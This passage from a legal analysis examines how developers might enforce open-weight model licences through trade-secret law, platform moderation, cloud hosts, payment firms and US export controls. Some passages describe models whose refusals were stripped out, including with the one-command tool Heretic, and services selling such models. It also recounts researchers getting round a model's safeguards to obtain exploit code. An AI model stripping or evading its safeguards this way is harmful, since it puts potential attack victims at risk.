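The 2016 federal statute applies to conduct abroad if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States, or if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company. Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows, and the Seventh Circuit held that this was enough. Motorola could therefore recover Hytera's profits from both foreign and American sales. The award under the statute was $135.8 million, plus twice that amount as exemplary damages. Motorola could not recover copyright damages for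 the foreign sales because it had not proved the necessary infringement in the United States.

Suppose a foreign company gets a stolen copy of the Californian developer's confidential model, fine-tunes it and promotes the result at a conference in San Francisco. Under the reasoning in *Hytera*, the developer could claim for the company's worldwide use of the model. If the company had fine-tuned the published model instead, the developer would have no trade secret to sue over, even if the company promoted the result in the United States.

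The US International Trade Commission can also ban imports of goods made with stolen trade secrets, even if the theft took place abroad. However, in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), the Federal Circuit held that this power covers physical articles and not digital files, so the Commission could not block a download of weights.

Sanctions can reach companies that ignore American courts. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 lets the US government sanction foreigners involved in significant thefts of trade secrets. The government first used it in February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft*. That October it sanctioned Ding's company in Shanghai and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a venture capital firm that had given the company seed funding (IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI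 theft* (2026)). The Treasury listing for one of the funds, in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), blocks all the fund's property under US jurisdiction and prohibits transactions with it, except for importing goods. China objected strongly (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). A developer can't impose such sanctions itself, and breaking the licence of a published model isn't a theft of trade secrets.

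### Rules in Europe, Japan and China

The EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a secret in nearly the same way as American law, so free publication ends protection there too. But it treats contracts differently. The Directive allows people to study and test any product that is available to the public, but if a product has gone only to selected recipients, a valid contract can forbid them to reverse engineer it. A confidential release in Europe could therefore protect the secrets inside a model better than one in California. The Directive also addresses leaks that destroy a secret, as in *Bunner*. A defendant can ask a court to lift an injunction once the information is public, unless the defendant was responsible for making it public.

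Japan protects some data that isn't secret. Since July 2019, its Unfair Competition Prevention Act has covered data that a business regularly supplies to particular people, holds electronically in significant quantity, and controls through measures such as passwords. Lawmakers had in mind businesses that sell access to large datasets to so many customers that secrecy is hard to prove. A file of weights arguably fits the definition, and the group of recipients can be large. The business can sue people who obtain the data by deception or unauthorised access, and some people who acquire it knowing it was obtained that way.

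The Japanese rule would suit a gated release with real access controls, but it doesn't protect weights that are also published for free, because the Act exempts data identical to information available to the public free of charge. If the Californian developer gave paying customers a model and then posted the same weights for everyone, it would lose this protection along with the trade secret.

Chinese law offers the best chance of a claim over weights that are no longer secret. In March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin against Yiruike, the company behind the B612 photo app. The court held that a model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests", according to China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025). National Law Review reports that the court applied Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses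 to act in good faith and follow commercial ethics. That clause doesn't require secrecy, so publication wouldn't automatically defeat a claim.

But Douyin had not given the public permission to copy its model. OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) describes the wrong as unauthorised use that caused economic harm. A company that downloads openly released weights has permission to use them, so the developer would have to argue that ignoring the safety terms was itself unfair competition. This argument might work against a competitor that removed the watermark and sold the model as its own. It would be much harder to make against someone who used the model to plan a cyberattack, because the developer's complaint would not be about competition.

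## Using model repositories, cloud hosts and payment firms

A hosting site can delete a model without owning any right in it, because the site controls the servers and its users accepted its rules when they opened their accounts. Those rules bind people whom the developer's licence doesn't. The stranger who copied the tax model had no agreement with the developer, but he had to accept the site's rules to upload his version. No developer seems to have sued over a safety term, but Henderson and Lemley note that platforms have suspended some accounts.

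However, a site enforces its own rules and usually has no obligation to the developer. It will help enforce a safety term only if its rules cover the same conduct or it chooses to cooperate.

### From a report to a closed account

Hugging Face hosts over 2 million models, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Anyone can report a model from a menu on its page, which opens a public discussion (Hugging Face's *Moderation*). A public report suits the case of the tax business, whose owner might correct her licence label once somebody points out the mistake. It is a poor way to report a model that someone has altered to remove its refusals, because it advertises the model to everyone who reads the page. Hugging Face also takes safety reports by email.

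Once Hugging Face staff have reviewed a report, they can lower the content's ranking, tag it "Not For All Audiences", disable access to it, ask the uploader to change it, or suspend or close the uploader's account. These steps are in the site's content policy, which ConductAtlas, a service that archives platforms' terms, reproduces in *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* adds that the company may ask the uploader of a high-risk model to put it behind a gate. That would especially help the Californian developer, because a gate on the re-uploaded copy could once again require new users to accept the safety terms.

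The response to a first report can be mild. In one case, a staff member flagged an application's page after a private report about images in its gallery (no-mad, in *Illegal or restricted content*). The owner could still open and edit the page, and could get it reinstated by removing the offending images or adding guardrails, then replying to the comment. The company says in its policy that it will act immediately on clear violations, which include attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas. It also reserves the right to moderate kinds of content that the policy doesn't mention if advances in AI create new risks (ConductAtlas, *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*).

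Hugging Face doesn't seem to treat removing a model's refusals as a violation in itself. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 language models on the site without the usual safeguards, and only 16.5 percent of them had the "Not For All Audiences" tag. The study treats the tag as a finding by the platform that a model broke its rules, but uploaders can add the tag themselves, and visitors can get past the resulting warning with one click. The developer's term requiring safeguards therefore gets little support from the site where enforcement is most needed.

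GitHub hosts many of the programs that run or modify models. Its *Acceptable Use Policies* give it "full discretion" to remove content and close accounts when users break its rules. The malware rule covers only content that directly supports active attacks and had no dual-use purpose beforehand, so a tool that both criminals and security testers might use can usually stay. GitHub is stricter about projects that encourage people to use AI to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. According to GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, staff judge such projects in context, including how the maintainers market and configure them and which sites they link to.

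When GitHub introduced the rule on sexual deepfakes in 2024, it told one project that it hoped the code would stay public with a few changes, such as removing links to sites that distribute these images (GitHub). GitHub's *Appeal and Reinstatement* gives users six months to appeal a decision and requires a person to decide the appeal.

Chinese repositories have somewhat different priorities. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) compared the rules of seven sites that host image models, including Alibaba's ModelScope. It found that ModelScope restricts sexual content, imitations of real people, hate, political misinformation and infringement of intellectual property, but found no specific restriction on violence or on illegal and regulated goods. Hugging Face had rules on violence and illegal goods but none on political misinformation. The sanctions listed by the Chinese AI service Kimi are similar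 to those of American services. Kimi may block content, freeze or close an account, or withdraw paid benefits, and users can appeal by email (Kimi's *Account suspension & appeals*).

Some uploaders use strict moderation against people who copy their models. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had pasted 107 irrelevant, politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 models. The developers called the phrases an anti-theft device, because they make copies easy to find in a search and may trigger removal if someone re-uploads the description to a heavily moderated site. The method doesn't depend on copyright, but anyone can defeat it by editing the description.

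### Copyright notices and other complaints

A copyright takedown notice puts more pressure on a site than an ordinary complaint. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host avoids liability for its users' infringements if it follows the Act's procedure, so it has a strong reason to remove whatever a valid notice identifies. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains that the company checks little beyond whether a notice meets the legal requirements. GitHub disables a repository if the notice covers all of it. If the notice covers only some files, the user gets about one business day to remove them. Copies made by other users stay up unless the notice includes them.

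Hugging Face follows a similar procedure. In *DMCA takedown notice* (no-mad), its staff told an uploader that they had to remove access to material after a complaint from a company, IGM, and explained how to send a counter-notice. Under the site's policy, the complainant has 14 US business days after a counter-notice to take legal action.

The notice must identify a copyrighted work, and GitHub doesn't accept such notices for other complaints, even about trade marks. The Californian developer would therefore have to claim a copyright in its weights that it probably doesn't have. The Act makes people liable for damages if they knowingly misrepresent that material infringes, but in *Lenz v. Universal* (2016) the Ninth Circuit asked only whether the sender honestly believed the claim. A developer can probably meet that test while the law on weights remains unsettled, but would find it much harder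 after a court had ruled that copyright doesn't cover weights.

The developer has a stronger claim if the re-uploader also copied its inference code or documentation. GitHub can't disable individual files, so it could take down the whole repository if the uploader ignored a notice about the code. But an uploader who reads the notice can delete the code and keep the weights.

A complaint under the platform's own rules doesn't require the developer to claim copyright or swear to anything, and the uploader can't get the model restored just by sending a counter-notice. But the platform is free to do nothing. The complaint should name the platform rule that the model breaks, since staff have no particular reason to interpret the developer's licence.

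### The freedom to remove and the duty to explain

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a host as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. Judges have applied this to decisions to remove material as well as to leave it up. The section separately protects a host that in good faith restricts access to material it considers violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Weights uploaded by a user seem to fit both provisions, though no court appears to have ruled on the question.

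The protection doesn't cover intellectual property claims or federal crimes. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that it also doesn't cover a company that calls a competitor's software objectionable in order to hurt the competitor. That could matter to GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and to other hosts that develop models themselves.

Section 230 also protects a host that refuses to remove anything, which is a drawback for the developer. But a host can still bind itself by promising to remove content. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman said that a Yahoo employee had promised to take down fake profiles of her and that the company then failed to do so. The Ninth Circuit held that section 230 barred her negligence claim but let her sue on the promise. A developer that wants dependable removal should therefore get a written commitment from the main platforms before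 it releases the model. Otherwise it mostly relies on their goodwill, although a California statute will place some duties on hosts from 2027.

EU law gives hosts less freedom. Under Article 16 of the *Digital Services Act* (2022), a host must let people report illegal content and must decide on their reports diligently. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, has its staff check every such report before acting (*EU Notices of Illegal Content*). If a report makes the illegality clear without detailed legal analysis, the host is treated as knowing about it and can become liable if it does nothing.

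Breaking a safety term probably does not make a model illegal content. As the European Commission's Virkkunen (2026) told the European Parliament, the Act leaves the definition of illegality to national law and, in exceptional cases, to other EU laws. Re-uploading a model under the wrong licence is at most a breach of contract. The Californian developer would do better to report a misused trade mark, or a model whose distribution is a crime in the country concerned.

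The Act also protects uploaders, giving a security researcher whose model is removed by mistake a clearer remedy in the EU than in the United States. A host that removes a model must give its reasons, whether it relied on the law or on its own rules. All but the smallest platforms must also hear complaints about such decisions, and the uploader can take an unresolved dispute to an independent body, whose decisions aren't binding. Hugging Face's policy includes this route (ConductAtlas). According to Virkkunen, the Act's safeguards have led platforms to restore millions of items. Most of these were presumably social media posts, but the number suggests that platforms often remove too much.

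### Cloud companies that run the models

Repositories control who can download a model, but they can't see what people do with it afterwards. A cloud company that runs the model for its customers can see how they use it, because prompts and answers pass through its machines. The company can filter them, keep records and close the account of someone who asks for help with a cyberattack. This restores much of the control that a developer gives up in an open-weight release, and it works even if the customer has never seen the developer's licence.

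Alibaba Cloud's own terms forbid users of a trial service on its Model Studio platform to remove labels such as "AI-generated", which resembles the Californian developer's watermark term. Companies that rent out only the machines have less control, because customers load the weights themselves and the companies don't normally inspect what the models produce. They can still end a customer's contract when somebody complains.

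A cloud company can act quickly, as Amazon did in January 2021 when it stopped hosting the social network Parler over posts that encouraged violence. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to take Parler back, but the network returned with a different host about five weeks after the cutoff.

People who want a model without safeguards can also switch hosts, and some companies compete for their business. Wang and colleagues found that one provider, Runware, offered 3,928 of the image models they had classed as harmful. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes Venice.ai, which commissioned a version of a Mistral model without the usual refusals and sells access to it. Venice also sells a version of a GLM model altered with Heretic, a tool that removes refusals with a single command.

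Even so, a developer has better prospects with cloud companies than with anonymous downloaders. Cloud companies are far fewer, have lawyers and known addresses, and often want early access to the next model. The developer could offer that access in return for a negotiated contract to enforce the weapons term. Such a contract would also be less vulnerable to Judge Alsup's objection in *Bright Data* to terms imposed on the mass market.

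### Payment firms and Civitai

Civitai is a site for sharing image-generation models. Many are adapters that make a larger model produce a particular style, character or person's face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) covers 231,252 models published there by January 2025 and reports that about 15 percent of the adapters imitated particular people.

That May, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the site acted under pressure from payment processors and deleted at least 50,000 models. The processors could threaten to stop handling payments without a court order or a claim to the models, and a site that sells subscriptions and credits to hobbyists can hardly ignore that threat.

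Payment firms could put similar pressure on individual sellers. Wang and colleagues found 1,393 distinct links to outside services in the descriptions of harmful image models, and 43 percent of those links led to sites such as Patreon and Ko-fi, where people charge for access. One seller's Ko-fi page recorded more than 3,000 payments.

Payment firms probably won't give a developer the same help in enforcing a licence term on weapons for a text model. 404 Media reports that the processors didn't want to be associated with nonconsensual pornography, and a breach of a model licence is unlikely to embarrass them as much. Their pressure can also affect lawful material. In July 2025, the games shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search results after payment firms objected, and then began to check which ones broke the rules. Payment firms have little influence over people who share models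 for free.

### What happened to the deleted models

Users began organising an archive of Civitai's models before the site announced the ban. They re-uploaded the models to Hugging Face under names like "Test model", so that nobody could find them by searching for a celebrity. A separate website listed where each one was. Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a list of the deleted models with their digital fingerprints, and the reporter looked them up on that website. By mid-July he had found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. That is about a tenth of the deleted models within roughly two months, and the true share was probably higher because he counted copies on only one host.

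Hugging Face could have used the same fingerprints to find the files automatically. Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms share such lists. But the method catches only exact copies, because changing one number in the weights produces a new fingerprint.

For *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a Transformer reporter sent Hugging Face links to models that appeared to break its ban on nonconsensual sexual content. The company removed some of them but left others up, and didn't close the accounts of the most prolific uploaders. One model, designed to produce a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, had been on the site for almost five months, so someone must have uploaded it before Civitai's ban.

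CivArchive, a site that catalogues models from other hosts and publishes no content rules, keeps many deleted models available. In data collected up to May 2026, Wang and colleagues found 8,318 harmful image models there, of which Civitai had already removed 997, or 12 percent. This figure doesn't show what share of removed models survived, which would be a better measure of how well removal works.

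Their data also show that almost half of the harmful models created across all eight sites in April 2025 appeared on CivArchive on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules in an earlier round of changes. CivArchive's models all come from other sites, so a bulk import by archivists seems more likely than thousands of separate decisions by developers, though Wang and colleagues describe the surge as a migration. New harmful uploads to Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May.

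These counts include much material that is legal in many countries. Wang and colleagues called a model harmful if its description advertised something that at least one major site restricts. Three quarters of these models produced sexual or nude images, and more than a third infringed intellectual property, often by imitating fictional characters. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, but its search terms included "girl" and "realistic", which also describe many harmless models.

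For language models, the best figures come from 10a Labs, which searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies that were easier to run. An AI classifier sorted the results, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. Three accounts had made 52 percent of the copies. One of them, which had made 936 copies, later disappeared from the site along with its models.

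10a Labs argues that such removals barely affect availability, because copies remain in other accounts and formats. This is plausible, since anyone with the original can compress it again, but the company didn't count how many of the 936 were still available elsewhere. The company also found that among 1,643 applications on GitHub that used these models, 43 percent mentioned Ollama, a program that installs a model with one command, while 14 percent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. If developers choose whatever is easiest to install, removing a model from convenient sources should reduce its use even when copies survive.

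No study seems to have tracked a sample of removed models daily to see how soon each one returned. Existing work shows that some return within weeks, but not how many never return.

### One removal, every country

When Hugging Face deletes a model, users in every country lose access to that copy at once, an effect a court judgment rarely has. National regulators can make use of this global reach. In November 2025, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about Australian law. Account holders worldwide now have to take steps to stop people using the models they upload to create child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face doesn't act on breaches it knows about, it risks penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

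Regulators don't always get such a broad result. In the same announcement, eSafety reported that a British company had withdrawn three services that create fake nude images, but only from Australia.

Removal also affects only the host's own service. Hugging Face can't delete a model from ModelScope, from a file-sharing network like the one that spread LLaMA in 2023, or from the laptop of someone who has already downloaded it. Rival hosts vary in how strictly they moderate. *Video Deepfake Abuse* left Tensor.art out of its search because that site actively moderates its models. The Californian developer would have to ask each host separately to remove its model. Removal would do the least to enforce its weapons term against the people most determined to break it, who can run the model on a machine that nobody else controls.

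## What export controls can and cannot reach

Export controls can apply to people who have not accepted a licence and do not use a hosting site. In the United States, the main ones are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Only the government can bring a case, so a developer can't use the EAR to enforce its own terms. The regulations also restrict what the developer may send abroad. But the government can use them for some of the same purposes as a licence's weapons term, such as keeping a model away from a foreign army.

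### What counts as an export

Whether a transfer needs an export licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. BIS assigns control numbers to the most sensitive items and specifies which destinations require a licence for each item. Other items under the EAR are classed as EAR99. People can send these to most countries without a licence, but they need one to send them to embargoed countries such as Cuba, to certain blacklisted organisations, or for certain purposes, such as making chemical weapons.

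Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is an export, even if nothing crosses a border. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so a Californian company can need a licence to show controlled technology to one of its own engineers. The EAR also cover re-exports, in which someone sends an item from one foreign country to another.

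Deemed exports don't include object code. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.15 Release*, letting a foreigner inspect an item counts as a release only if the inspection reveals technology or source code. Weights resemble object code in that people can't read them, so a developer could argue that it doesn't need a licence to give them to a foreign employee in its own office. BIS took a different view in January 2025, when it classified the weights of the most advanced models as technology, but it has since withdrawn that rule.

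### Why most open weights fall outside the rules

The EAR don't apply to technology or software that is already public. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, an unclassified item counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries or public websites. Weights posted on an open page under the MIT licence meet this definition, and anyone can then send the file to any country without a licence from BIS. The exclusion makes practical sense because restricting the export of one copy achieves nothing when a foreign government can download its own.

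BIS has made two exceptions to the rule that published material falls outside the EAR. Some published encryption software remains covered, and so do files posted online that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun. BIS could try to add a third exception for weights by amending the regulation, without waiting for Congress.

### Gated downloads and pass-on terms

Safety terms make it less certain that the exclusion applies. If the Californian developer's gate automatically approves everyone who creates an account and accepts the licence, the weights are still available to anyone, much like a subscription open to all. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* describes a qualifying website more strictly, as one with "no access controls", but that phrase isn't in the regulation, and a gate that admits everybody barely restricts access. If the developer reviews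 applications by hand and rejects some, the weights probably aren't published. Evidence that the gate was selective would help the developer prove a trade secret, but would also help the government prove that the weights were under the EAR.

Charging for the download probably makes no difference. BIS treated price as relevant in guidance reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), but the current definition expressly includes paid subscriptions.

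The weapons term restricts use, not sharing, so it shouldn't affect the exclusion. The pass-on term is more of a problem because it literally restricts further dissemination. The developer can reply that the GNU General Public License also attaches conditions to redistribution, and that open-source projects have long treated software under it as published. A licence that lets anyone share a file with anyone, on conditions, also differs from one that limits who may have the file. This argument would probably succeed, but no court appears to have considered it. A developer whose licence bans sharing complete copies would have a much weaker case.

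At present, losing the exclusion would have modest consequences. No control number specifically covers model weights, so most would be EAR99 items and could go to most countries without a licence. But a developer that posts weights openly online can't tell whether a downloader is in Cuba or works for a blacklisted company. To be safe, it would have to check identities, and an article in Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access. The developer can reduce the risk of losing the exclusion by stating in the pass-on term that anyone may share the weights with anyone, as long as the terms go with them.

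### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

BIS has created a control number for model weights only once, in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the number covered closed weights trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, roughly twice as many as the most advanced models of the time had needed. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere abroad, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 close partners if they stored the weights securely. BIS would normally have refused licences for companies based elsewhere.

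The rule exempted open weights. A developer that wanted to send its closed model to an Indian company would have expected to be refused permission, but it could have published the same weights worldwide without asking.

The rule also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model, so it would have covered fewer closed models as open models improved. When a company trained an open model further and kept the result private, the rule applied only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the model's total training operations, including the extra training, whichever was higher. A company starting from an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could have added about 6.7 × 10^25 before the rule applied.

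The rule also covered closed weights trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls. Foreign developers could have avoided this by publishing their weights, which gave them a reason to choose an open release. That is the wrong incentive if the aim is to keep dangerous models away from hostile users.

No developer ever had to comply with the rule. In May 2025, when most of its requirements were due to take effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rescission removed the control number for weights.

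### The June 2026 orders to Anthropic

By then, the government had used a different power to control a model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a specific company needs a licence for specific transfers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world.

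The US government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese lab known for open releases. If the tests were sound, a foreign attacker could have used other models to obtain everything in the report that the order withheld.

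The letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds were open to challenge, as Mayer Brown explains. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't identify that item. A licence requirement for every foreigner was also hard to justify under a provision about the intelligence services of particular countries.

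The most novel step was to treat the use of a hosted model as an export. Users of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving foreigners remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

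Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its software team included Canadians working in Canada, who had lost access to the model they relied on. The company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Its complaint alleged that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and other laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)).

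The court never ruled on the question. On 26 June, Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Legion then dropped its suit, according to its law firm (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

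The government therefore never had to defend its theory that access to a hosted model is an export, and it could use the theory again. The 2018 Act would also hinder a future challenger, because it exempts BIS's decisions from most of the statute that normally lets people sue federal agencies. The challenger would probably have to show that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution.

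### Whether an order could stop an open-weight release

An order against an open-weight release would be easier to justify in one respect, because a developer that posts weights for foreigners to download sends the file itself abroad, and the government wouldn't need its disputed theory about remote access. But the government would have to issue the order before the release, while the weights were still private and therefore under the EAR.

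The developer would reply that the act of publishing takes the weights out of the EAR. Official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) supports this. It says a researcher needs no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, because the rules don't cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". If the same principle applies to weights, nobody needs a licence to publish them. The exceptions for encryption and gun files also support this reading, since BIS would hardly have needed them if it could already stop people from publishing.

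The government would answer that the definition covers only what is already public. On this view, weights that a developer only plans to publish are still subject to the EAR, and section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR. The developer seems to have the better argument, at least under the current regulation.

In practice, the government could probably delay a release. Anthropic objected to the order it received but complied the same day, and a developer facing criminal penalties would probably do the same. The government may not even need an order. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic has since promised to give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so the government should often know about a release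 in time to object. A permanent ban would need a firmer legal basis, such as an amendment to the definition of "published", and would then have to survive a free-speech challenge.

### Free speech and permission to publish

US courts are especially suspicious of rules that require people to get official permission before they speak, known as prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and, if it wants to stop a film, must go to court and justify the ban.

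The best-known First Amendment challenge to export controls began when Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program and the government told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that his source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and no court could review their refusals. But the panel stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion for rehearing by a larger panel, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code,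 and that decision still stands.

Files for 3D-printed guns are more like weights, because a machine can use them directly. In 2013, the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its files for a plastic pistol while it sought permission to publish them. By then, people had downloaded the pistol file about 100,000 times. The group sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued. The court held that national security outweighed the harm of a temporary restriction, and did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states went to court to stop it. BIS added its exception for gun files in 2020.

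Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article in Lawfare argues instead that a language model is a model of expression, so any restriction on it should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional, but not that safety laws in general are.

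The copyright question matters here because a file of weights is harder to call its developer's speech if nobody chose the numbers in it. But the First Amendment can protect information that nobody composed. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of data about doctors' prescriptions, and described creating and spreading information as speech. Publishing weights conveys information to people, since researchers study them to learn how models work.

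A court might well decide that weights are partly informative and partly functional. The Second Circuit took this view of DeCSS, the DVD decryption program, in *Universal v. Corley* (2001). Under its approach, the government may restrict what code does if the restriction serves a substantial interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. Preventing attacks on power grids would surely be a substantial interest. The government would find it harder to justify restricting a model that gives attackers no more help than models already available.

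*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This seems sensible, because published criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge would place little burden on the government and would fix the faults that the panel found in *Bernstein*. An order like the one to Anthropic, which took effect immediately and gave few reasons, would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge if BIS used it to stop a publication.

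### Controls on chips, customers and Americans

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the most obvious chokepoint, because anyone who wants to run a large model for many users needs a lot of advanced chips.

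The rule that rescinded the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and tightened control over those chips. Suppliers need a licence to provide them to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined power. That is about 760 high-end chips by the conversion Perkins Coie used for the earlier rule. Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over linked data centres, and they need a licence if they start serving such customers after buying the chips. The rule exempts recommendation systems like those used by online shops.

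The rule would cover a Chinese company that rents this much computing power in Malaysia to run a public American model, even though the weights themselves are outside the EAR. But the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on what it does with the model, so it restricts a Chinese hospital company as much as a Chinese arms maker and doesn't restrict a criminal gang in Europe.

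Export controls also miss small projects. Chinese researchers built the military tool ChatBIT by fine-tuning a small Llama model on little data, which takes far fewer than 760 chips. Removing a model's refusals can take even less computing power.

BIS can also target particular organisations by putting them on its Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to send them items subject to the EAR. Cremean (2026) counts this list, along with controls on end uses and end users, among the catch-all powers that the 2018 Act expanded. Listing can cut a company off from American chips, but it can't stop the company from downloading published weights, because these aren't subject to the EAR.

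The export rule closest to a model licence's ban on weapons use restricts what people do. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, a US person needs a government licence to knowingly support certain activities, such as developing chemical or nuclear weapons or working for Chinese military intelligence. The rule can apply even if none of the items involved are subject to the EAR. An American engineer who fine-tuned a public Llama model for Chinese military intelligence without a government licence could therefore commit a crime, although anyone may send the weights to China. This would be true even if the engineer got the file from a stranger and never accepted Meta's licence. But the rule covers only Americans, American companies and people in the United States, and its list of activities is much shorter than the list of banned uses in a typical model licence.

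### Penalties and their reach abroad

The maximum civil penalty for breaking the EAR is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The 2025 amount still applies because the government made no inflation adjustment for 2026, Baker McKenzie reports. A free download has no price, so the fixed sum would normally be the limit for each violation. But if BIS counted every unlawful download separately, 1,000 of them could in theory cost a developer $374 million. Wilful violations are crimes, with up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also bar an offender from exporting.

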